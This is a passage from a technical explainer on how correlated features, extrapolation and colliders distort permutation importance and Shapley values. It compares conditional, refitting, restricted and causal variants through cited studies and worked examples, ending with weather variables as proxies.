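To see what goes wrong inside a forest, they used an even simpler case, in which $y$ equals $x_1$ plus a little noise and $x_2$ has no effect. The two features again had a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points lay close to the diagonal of a square. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, as they should. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low had almost no points. Each tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box, so a box covering the empty corner must extend far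 enough to include some. If it extends towards higher $x_2$, it includes points where both features are high, and the prediction is high. If it extends towards lower $x_1$, it includes points where both are low, and the prediction is low.

A forest averages over trees of both kinds, so its predictions in the empty corners depend on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into those corners, which makes $x_2$ appear important. For neural networks, the problem was that predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to the next, which increased the error after shuffling.

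Hooker and colleagues also found that, in hourly bike-rental data, temperature ranked high in the forest's permutation importance but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. An analyst who kept only the top features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later analysis worse.

### Remedies and their costs

There are two ways to avoid extrapolation: make the shuffled rows realistic, or retrain the model so that it never has to predict for unrealistic ones. Hooker and colleagues compare four methods based on these ideas:

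| Method | Extra work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle conditionally, keep the model | A model of each feature given the others | Depends on how good those models are |
| Delete the feature and retrain | One new model per feature | The new model has one column fewer, which complicates statistical comparison |
| Shuffle the feature and retrain | One new model per feature | Can make useless features look significant |
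| Shuffle conditionally and retrain | Both kinds of extra model | Costs the most |

With squared error and the best possible model, all four estimate the same quantity. In the ten-feature simulation, they ranked the features in the same order, whichever kind of model Hooker and colleagues used.

For conditional shuffling in a forest, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues use the splits that the trees have already made:

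1. Measure a tree's accuracy on the rows left out of its training.
2. Collect every value at which the tree splits one of the other features, and use these values to divide the rows into cells.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Average the loss of accuracy over all the trees.

This method needs no extra model, but its cells are coarse. In their simulation, correlated features with little or no effect still scored somewhat too high, though much less than under ordinary shuffling. The method's effect on a real ranking can be modest. In their data on 310 protein fragments, one property rose from 11th to 7th place, and two others that had ranked above it fell below it.

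Conditional shuffling for other kinds of model requires a way to generate realistic values of one feature from the rest. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) includes several. The fastest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution and works only for numerical columns. Tree-based methods can also handle categories such as season or sex, but some take much more time and memory.

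Retraining avoids the need to model the features. Shuffling before retraining keeps the number of columns the same, which makes the two models easier to compare, but it can produce false positives. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to the table, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten, and tested whether the noise features improved the predictions. A sound test at the 5% level should wrongly find that such features help about 5% of the time. The rate was well above 5% in many settings when the comparison model used shuffled columns, especially with many noise features, but it stayed close to 5% when the model used conditionally generated columns. Hooker and colleagues therefore regard shuffling conditionally and retraining as "essentially the gold standard".

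None of these methods stops the original model from relying on the wrong feature. Fröhlich and colleagues try to prevent that during training by reweighting the rows at each split so that the feature under consideration has little or no correlation with the others. In their simulations, this consistently improved the importance scores, and the forest predicted ordinary test data about as well as a standard one. Stronger weighting identifies the drivers better, but it leaves fewer effective rows for each split and eventually makes the predictions worse.

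### A test for unreliable scores

Because the remedies take substantial resources, an analyst may first want to know whether a ranking needs one. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests that measures extrapolation directly. A tree makes its prediction for a row from the training rows in the same leaf, the final box of the tree. If shuffling has moved the row to a region without data, those training rows will be far from it.

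Changing any column normally increases the distance somewhat, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training, shuffle it as well, and use the resulting distances as a baseline. They then randomly swap the two distances within each row many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

In a simulation with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, a test for dependence between features gave those two p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but depend on each other completely. At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, but the permutation scores were hardly inflated. On a table of 178 wines, the p-values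 were lower for the features whose permutation importance most exceeded their conditional importance, such as alcohol and colour intensity.

The test fails when a table has many columns, because distances between rows become similar whether or not the features are related. Before applying the test to gene activity data, Foote and Krizanc combined 630 genes into seven summary columns. They had only 34 test patients, so the results were suggestive at best.

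The test can show that a score involves extrapolation, but not what the right score would be. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the truth, which is questionable. In one of their simulations, the outcome was the sum of eight features, so all eight had the same effect. Six of the features formed two correlated groups, and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last and conditional importance ranked them first, so neither ranking reflected the equal effects.

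### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, have a newer way to keep shuffled rows realistic:

1. Convert every column to a normal distribution, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the other features.
3. Shuffle only the residuals, the part of the feature that the prediction misses.
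4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions and convert the result back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the observed range. If the converted columns follow a joint normal distribution, the new rows have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues compared ordinary and restricted shuffling on the ten-feature simulation. The correct score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.167 when the features are independent, and the correct conditional score is 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, ordinary shuffling still scored both features near 0.167 in linear models and neural networks, and higher in forests. Hooker and colleagues had found inflated scores in neural networks too, so the result can vary between networks. Restricted shuffling brought the scores close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks, with more variation for forests.

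The effect was far larger on a table of Boston house prices. A linear regression that included the products of pairs of features predicted well, with a test R² of about 0.92. Under ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The variance of the house prices is only about 84, so shuffling this column made the predictions much worse than giving every house the average price. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to highways became the top features.

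The random forest's scores hardly changed on the same data, the reverse of what happened in the ten-feature simulation. This is probably because a forest only averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, while the product of two features can become very large in an unrealistic row. An analyst therefore can't assume that permutation importance is more reliable for regression than for forests.

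The size of the correction also depends on the method. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a second kind of restricted shuffling, which replaces the feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff. This method left the zoning score at 54, compared with 0.72 for the first method.

### What conditional scores hide

The main objection to conditional importance is that it answers a different question. It measures what a feature adds once the model has all the others, and a strong driver adds little if another column carries nearly the same information. Burk and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise. Two other features have no effect, and one of them, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. They trained random forests on 5,000 simulated rows and computed three scores, which are comparable only within a column:

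| Feature | Permutation | Conditional | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (coefficient 2) | 6.67 | 3.06 | 0.753 |
| $x_2$ (no effect, correlated with $x_1$) | 0.152 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| $x_3$ (coefficient 1) | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.498 |
| $x_4$ (no effect, independent) | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

Permutation importance inflates $x_2$ here, but not enough to change the order of the drivers. Conditional importance removes nearly all of that inflation. It also reduces the ratio of $x_1$'s importance to $x_3$'s from 3.7 to 1.6, although their squared coefficients differ by a factor of four.

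Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give a formula for this loss. In a linear model whose features have variance 1, a feature with coefficient $\beta$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one other feature has a conditional importance proportional to

$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the feature keeps 19% of the score it would have if independent. At 0.99 it keeps 2%, and an independent feature with 15% of its coefficient would rank above it. In the ten-feature simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correct conditional score of 0.033 and rank below $x_7$, which scores 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large. Someone using this ranking to look for drivers might discard two of the stronger ones.

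Hooker and colleagues call this loss the compensation effect but still prefer conditional scores. Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as serious as extrapolation. Simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) support their concern, since scores computed by refitting the model substantially underestimated drivers with a correlation of 0.8. *iLOCO* (2025) explains that removing both correlated features together can reveal the problem, because accuracy then falls sharply even though each feature scores near zero alone.

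Zhu and Apley propose a score that avoids both problems by changing each feature only slightly. They divide the feature's range into short intervals. For each row, they move the feature from one end of its interval to the other and record the change in the prediction. They add up these changes across the range to get curves that show how the predictions depend on the feature. The importance score is the variance of these curves. The altered rows stay close to real ones, and in a linear model the score is $\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, whatever the correlation. In their tests, the rankings agreed with permutation importance when correlations were mild and were more reliable when correlations were strong, and the calculation was much faster.

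However, this score describes the model, so it can't correct for a model's reliance on the wrong feature. In the invented case above, it would give $x_2$ a score of $w^2$, or 0.09, where conditional importance gives zero. It would also assign some importance to shoe size in a forest that has learned to use it.

Sometimes the data can't show which of two features matters. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), Verdinelli and Wasserman estimate what a feature's refitting importance would be if it were independent of the other features. This widens the confidence interval. In *Feature Importance* (2023), they note that the interval becomes infinitely wide when the correlation is perfect, and they think it makes sense to say that the importance can't be estimated in that case. This seems right, because if two columns always move together, no row shows what happens when only one of them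 changes.

### When each score is the right one

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, argue that no single score is correct for every purpose. They imagine a company with two new screening tests for a disease. A clinic that can afford only one test should choose the one that predicts the disease better by itself, but a clinic that already uses an established test should choose the one that adds more to it. These choices can differ when the tests provide overlapping information. Their software lets the analyst set how strongly two features must be related before the shuffling accounts for the relation, so the score can lie anywhere between ordinary and conditional importance.

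The choice of score depends on the decision:

- **A sensor might fail.** Permutation importance is suitable, because a broken sensor really can produce readings that don't fit the other columns. The unrealistic rows are then the ones that matter.
- **A clinic wants to stop collecting a measurement.** Refitting importance shows how much accuracy it would lose. If several measurements might go, the clinic should test them together.
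- **A biologist is looking for genes that might cause a disease.** Conditional importance gives lower scores to genes that merely lie close to a causal one, so it helps to narrow the search. Groups of near-duplicates need a separate check.
- **An analyst wants to know how strongly a model responds to each of several correlated features.** The score of Zhu and Apley is the best fit, provided that the model itself is sound.

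Conditional importance exposed shoe size only because the table included age. Without that column, shoe size would have kept a high score.

Comparing permutation and conditional importance is still useful, because a feature that scores much lower on the second needs an explanation. It may have no effect on the outcome, like shoe size, or it may have a real effect but also a near-duplicate in the table. Both cases can produce the same pair of scores, so the analyst has to ask someone who knows what causes the outcome.

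## Why Shapley values credit features that do not drive the outcome

Correlated features cause a similar problem for Shapley values, because calculating $v(S)$ requires predictions for rows in which only the features in $S$ are known. A trained model needs a number in every column, so the analyst must choose values for the other columns or accept the software's default.

### Two ways to fill in hidden features

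Marginal Shapley values take the hidden values from rows across the whole dataset. Conditional Shapley values take them only from rows that are similar in the features already revealed. Suppose the first thing revealed about a child is an age of six. The marginal version averages the model's predictions over the shoe sizes of all the children, including the oldest, while the conditional version uses the shoe sizes of six-year-olds. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the hidden features,

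$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

A small invented case shows how far apart they can be. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$ completely. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the expected predictions are:

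| Features revealed | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is hidden. The average of $x_1$ is 0 over all rows, but 0.9 over rows with $x_2 = 1$. With two features there are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two steps. The marginal values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

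and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.9) = 0.55 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.45$$

Conditional Shapley values give nearly half the credit to $x_2$, a feature that the model never uses. This feature also gets credit when importance is averaged over all rows to rank the features. The global SHAP importance is 0.80 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the marginal version, and 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$ in the conditional version.

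The marginal version looks better here only because the model uses the right feature. Suppose instead that $x_1$ drives the outcome but the model has learned $f = x_2$. This can happen in training when two columns predict about equally well, as with ad spend in the subscription example. The marginal values for the same row become 0 for the driver and 1 for the proxy. They describe the model correctly, but someone who read them as advice would change $x_2$, which would not affect the outcome. The conditional values become 0.45 for the driver and 0.55 for the proxy, a near-even split that reflects how much information the two columns share but does not identify which one drives the outcome.

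### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP's developers originally defined its scores with conditional expectations. These are hard to estimate, so the software approximated them with marginal expectations, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this effort was misguided because the marginal version was correct in the first place.

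Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the real world from the number entered into the model. A patient's blood pressure may be linked to their weight, but typing a different number into the blood pressure column doesn't change the number in the weight column. To find out how much one input contributes to the output, an analyst should therefore set that input and average the output as the other inputs vary normally. This average is the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues also point out that under the conditional version, a feature can get a nonzero score even if the model doesn't use it.

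Software now largely follows this view. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree models, use the marginal version by default, under the unfortunate name "interventional". As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains, the intervention is on the inputs of the prediction algorithm and ignores how the features affect one another in the real world. The resulting scores therefore don't measure the effect of changing a feature in the real world.

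One objection to marginal Shapley values is that they require predictions for impossible rows, the extrapolation problem that also affects permutation importance. Another response is that the right version depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020), co-written by Scott Lundberg, tested this with one example for each side.

For the marginal side, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, however. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is

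$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average. (A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, which is what they measured.) The test also concerned the lender's prediction, not the applicant's behaviour. An applicant who closed some bank accounts might get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

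Chen and colleagues give an example that favours conditional Shapley values. They used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Marginal Shapley values are zero for the genes the lasso drops, even those among the 40. Conditional values share the credit within each correlated group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40.

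A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would therefore prefer the conditional ranking, but changing the model worked about as well. Marginal values for an elastic net, a similar model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, also recovered more genes than marginal values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The simulated response depended only on noise and genes in the table. If the table lacked a confounder, sharing credit more widely could just add more genes that don't affect the response.

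Conditional values could also help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues used survey data from 25,535 people to train a model that predicted who would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit although the model never had it as an input. That credit would be misleading in a list of the features the model uses.

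### When a decisive feature scores zero

A group of researchers that includes Joao Marques-Silva disputes that Shapley values describe even the model reliably. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes/no features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

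All four rows are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. In the top row, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees a prediction of 1, and changing $x_2$ alone has no effect. Yet $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.25.

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero because its contributions in the two orders cancel. The average prediction is 0.75. If $x_1$ is revealed first, the expected prediction rises by 0.25 to 1. If $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected prediction rises to 1.25, and revealing $x_1$ then lowers it by 0.25. Each order has a weight of one half, so the weighted contributions of $x_1$ are +1/8 and −1/8.

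To avoid relying on an example built to fail, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two decision trees from earlier publications. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In a tree that diagnoses a disease from symptoms such as vomiting and seizures, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases, or 19.7%. In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases, or 16.8%. The cases are all possible combinations of feature values, many of which may be rare in practice, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower. Real models often have continuous inputs and outputs, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same fault.

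A more serious objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Shapley values measure changes in the expected prediction, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise it. Relevance concerns what would guarantee this one prediction. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of zero importance, such as a feature having no effect on the model's prediction near one row and having no effect anywhere. They argue that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods target the same meaning. In the example, $x_2$ has no effect on the prediction only when $x_1 = 1$.

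The fault also matters less when ranking features than when explaining a single prediction. The mean absolute Shapley value over the four rows is 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. This is a reasonable summary, because changing $x_2$ moves the prediction by 2 whenever $x_1 = 0$, and changing $x_1$ never moves it by more than 1.5.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different $v(S)$, which equals 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the top features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0 on images of digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the flower dataset. Low overlap also doesn't show which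 ranking is more useful.

The corrected scores still describe only the model, so if a model relied entirely on insulin to predict kidney disease, insulin would get all the credit. Létoffé and colleagues also say that having domain experts assess SHAP results for complex models is error-prone, but they don't test this.

### How a collider reverses a feature's apparent effect

Even a perfect model can produce Shapley values that point the wrong way. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

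$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. What a patient eats that morning has no connection with whether they have the disease.

Carbohydrates and diabetes both affect glucose, so glucose is a collider. Once the reading is known, carbohydrates and diabetes become competing explanations for it. The probability of diabetes is

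$$P(Y=1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\big(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The minus sign in front of $C$ means that, for a given reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. For a reading of 145:

| Carbohydrate intake | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
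| 60 | 109 | 149 | 99% |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 15% |

After the larger breakfast, the reading lies exactly halfway between the two expected values. It gives no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 15%.

A carbohydrate intake of 100 doesn't change the probability if it is revealed first, but lowers it from 81% to 15% if it is revealed after the glucose reading. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.33. Over many patients, a SHAP chart would show that high carbohydrate intake goes with a lower risk of diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

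The model should use carbohydrate intake, because a doctor who knows about the breakfast can interpret the glucose reading better. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, since it helps by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Switching to marginal Shapley values wouldn't solve the problem, because at any given glucose level the model's prediction falls as carbohydrate intake rises, and so do the marginal values.

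The breakfast result is absurd enough that most people would question it. Martin and Haufe also simulated a more dangerous case, in which a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both body mass index and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. When both measures were in the table, the Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk. A doctor who relied on them to decide whether to recommend weight loss would get the wrong answer.

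### Shapley values in a causal context

To remove this error, Martin and Haufe change how the calculation treats the features revealed earlier, which they call the context. Ordinary Shapley values observe the context. Their causal-context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, set it by intervention:

$$\phi^{cc}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\big)$$

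If someone sets the glucose value, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so the two are no longer competing explanations for it. Carbohydrate intake then scores zero for every patient. Glucose keeps its credit because nothing else in the example affects carbohydrate intake, so setting carbohydrate intake has the same result as observing it.

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley values do not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. For the patient with an intake of 100 and a reading of 145, the prediction equals the average of 15%, so the gap is zero. The ordinary Shapley values of −0.33 and +0.33 sum to zero, but the cc-Shapley values of 0 and +0.33 sum to +0.33.

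A feature can also have a high cc-Shapley value without driving the outcome. Glucose scores high although it is an effect of diabetes in this example, so lowering it would not remove the disease. The method still gives some credit to features that share a confounder with the outcome. In the reading example, shoe size would get credit from every context that leaves out age, and those contexts have half the total weight.

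Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley values, which set the feature of interest by intervention as well. Do-Shapley values are zero for both carbohydrates and glucose, because neither causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe regard this as a limitation, since a doctor needs glucose for the diagnosis, but zero is correct for someone deciding what to change.

The method requires the analyst to know the causal diagram and assume that no confounder is missing from it. The calculation also requires two models for each feature in each context, and the number of contexts doubles with every added feature.

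Martin and Haufe ran a test on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal diagram earlier research had established. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. On its own, PKC has a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. Many high values of P38 also got negative Shapley values, and the cc-Shapley values were closer to P38's simple association with PKA. For Jnk, all the measures were similar.

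This suggests that collider bias can affect real data, but it isn't strong evidence that the new scores are correct. Martin and Haufe calculated both kinds of score on data simulated from a model they had fitted to the diagram, so an error in the diagram would affect the results. They also judged the scores mainly by whether they agreed with simple associations, which can be spurious. A better test would be to change the level of a protein and see whether PKA responds as the scores suggest.

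### What causal knowledge changes

Other methods use causal knowledge to explain a model's predictions. *Causal Shapley Values* fills in the hidden features with the values they would take if someone had set the revealed ones in the real world. Asymmetric Shapley values still fill in the hidden features conditionally on the revealed ones, but use only orders that reveal causes before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses this approach for genetic data.

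The invented case with $f = x_1$ shows how much the causal diagram matters. For the row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is:

| Method | $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | A third variable affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Causal | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 |
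| Asymmetric | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

All three columns use the same data and model and differ only in the causal diagram. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, then $x_2$ should get credit even though the model does not use it, because raising $x_2$ would raise $x_1$ and therefore the prediction.

These scores still depend on what the model has learned. Suppose again that $x_1$ drives the outcome, $x_2$ is an effect of $x_1$, and the model uses $x_2$. Causal Shapley values credit $x_2$ with 0.55 and $x_1$ with 0.45. Asymmetric values do better, crediting $x_2$ with 0.1 and $x_1$ with 0.9. In the breakfast example, however, Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values again made carbohydrates appear to lower the risk, because the model's prediction falls as carbohydrate intake rises.

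### Learning the causal diagram from data

Most analysts don't have a complete causal diagram, so some methods try to infer one from the table. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine two existing algorithms with Shapley values:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once some of the others are held fixed, and works out the direction of some of the remaining links.
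2. The IDA algorithm estimates the strength of each link by regression. The method multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and adds up the paths.
3. The method computes Shapley values, filling in each hidden feature from its causes in the diagram.
4. It multiplies each value by the feature's share of the total causal effect, and rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

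Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to a feature with no causal path to the outcome. Ng and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on the risk. For one prediction, Kernel SHAP, a standard version of SHAP, gave coffee 1.95 and smoking 3.24. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0 and smoking 5.35, close to the 5.22 that SHAP gives smoking when coffee isn't in the table.

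The simulation met all the method's assumptions, and the PC algorithm recovered the true diagram. On real data, the benefit is much less clear. Using data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance to see how quickly its predictions improved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.859 on the bowel data and Kernel SHAP scored 0.855. On the cancer data, both scored about 0.627. These differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they cause anything, so the test can't show that Causal SHAP finds drivers.

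Algorithms that infer a causal diagram make different assumptions about the data. In a test with 3,000 simulated systems, Martin and Haufe used DirectLiNGAM, which finds the direction of effects by assuming that they are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. When a context feature was mainly a collider, observing it considerably changed the apparent effect of another feature, but intervening on it did not. Causal SHAP also assumes linear effects, but it fills in hidden features with normally distributed noise. It uses the PC algorithm, which often leaves some directions undecided. With only two correlated features, for example, the PC algorithm can't tell which affects the other.

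Both approaches assume that no important variable is missing, which is the hardest assumption to defend. In the subscription example, the table lacked product need, which affects both discounts and renewal. No measured variable fully accounts for the link between discounts and renewal, so with enough data, the PC algorithm would keep it. Causal SHAP could then treat the link as an effect of discounts. Ng and colleagues plan to address missing variables with a different algorithm.

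People who know the field often can't supply a full causal diagram but do know that some features come before others, so *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) relies on these partial orderings. For instance, a sales team knows that it sets a discount before the customer decides whether to renew. This rules out an effect of renewal on the discount, but the analyst still has to ask how the team chose which customers got a discount.

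## Weather variables as stand-ins

A weather column can score high without affecting the outcome, because season and place affect both the weather and many of the outcomes people want to predict. The column can still look more trustworthy than one for discounts or bug reports, because any effect must run from the weather to the outcome. For example, warm days may bring out more cyclists, but the number of cyclists doesn't change the temperature.

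### Why weather columns rank high

Weather records exist for almost every place and day, but few other causes of crop yield are recorded so widely. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, built 37 climate features for more than 30,000 points around the world. A real harvest also depends on crop variety, soil, pests and field management, which are much harder to record on that scale. When those columns are missing, weather columns can receive some of their importance, as insulin did when diabetes was missing.

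Most weather variables also follow the season. Suppose the temperature at one site is $T = s + a$, where $s$ is the normal temperature for the date and $a$ is that day's departure from it. Let $s$ have a standard deviation of 8 degrees over the year and $a$ one of 3 degrees, with no correlation between them. Now take an outcome that rises and falls with $s$ for reasons unrelated to temperature, such as the holiday calendar. Temperature alone then accounts for this share of its variation:

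$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s)+\text{Var}(a)} = \frac{64}{64+9} \approx 0.88$$

An analyst can check for this by replacing each reading with its departure from normal, $a$. In this example, $a$ accounts for none of the variation in the outcome. If the outcome depended on temperature, $a$ would account for 9/73 of that variation, or about 12%. Even that small share should be easy to tell from zero with a few years of daily data.

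Weather columns also overlap heavily with one another, partly because analysts derive several from the same reading. In *From Black Box to Insight* (Vu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of wildfire prediction, the table for California has eight weather columns built from four daily measurements: rainfall, average wind speed, and the highest and lowest temperatures. One derived column is the gap between the two temperatures, and another is the ratio of wind speed to the highest temperature. Three more columns mark the season, which the temperatures already reflect.

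Missing readings can create another kind of overlap. In a second table, covering the Mediterranean, about a third of the readings in two land-temperature columns were missing, and Vu and colleagues filled the gaps with each column's average. Satellites usually can't measure land temperature through cloud, so a value exactly equal to the average may often mark a cloudy day.

### Four roles of a weather variable

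A high-scoring weather column can be there for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Role | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Wind blows a branch onto a power line | Watch the forecast and reduce the damage |
| Cause acting through a mediator | Rain waters crops by keeping the soil moist | Measure and manage the mediator |
| Stand-in for season or location | Cold days coincide with the Christmas rush | Plan by the calendar or the place |
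| Stand-in for another weather variable | Dry air accompanies a lack of rain | Find the real cause before paying for protection |

Wind is a direct cause of power-line fires. Nobody can change the wind, but a utility can reduce the risk that it starts a fire. Slides published by ESIG, a technical association for the power industry, describe two ways to do this. A utility can turn off the power during severe weather, so that branches and debris don't touch live lines, or use a setting that cuts the power within a tenth of a second of a branch striking the line. For these decisions, it matters little that nobody can control the model's top feature.

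A farmer can't control rain but can change soil moisture directly by irrigating. If the table includes soil moisture, rain may rank low because soil moisture mediates its effect, which is also why smoking came last in the kidney example.

The direction of the effect can also depend on how long ago the weather occurred. WSAB (2026), a draft response by California's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, quotes the state regulator's description of the January fires in Los Angeles, which broke out in extreme wind and very dry air after two wet years of heavy vegetation growth. Recent rain makes a fire less likely, but rain from the year before can make one worse by adding fuel. A single rainfall column that mixes the two could get an importance score close to zero. Clearing vegetation is the equivalent of irrigation here, because vegetation is the mediator.

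**Stand-in for season or location.** If a shop calls in extra staff whenever the temperature falls below 5°C, because cold days used to coincide with the Christmas rush, it will be short-staffed in a mild December. The simplest remedy is to give the model separate columns for the date and the site. One of the models in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) predicts whether roads will freeze, and one of its features is the number of days between the current date and 10 January. Temperature's importance score may still include the effects of season or location after these columns are added, just as the forest in the reading example used shoe size even though it had age. But the analyst can then compare warm and cold days at the same time of year.

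A model may use humidity as a stand-in for rainfall. This makes little difference to a forecast as long as the two keep moving together, but it matters a great deal to an investment decision. A grower who mistakes humidity for the cause might mist the air when the crop needs water at its roots. Comparing departures from normal doesn't separate the two variables, because months with unusually little rain tend to have drier air too.

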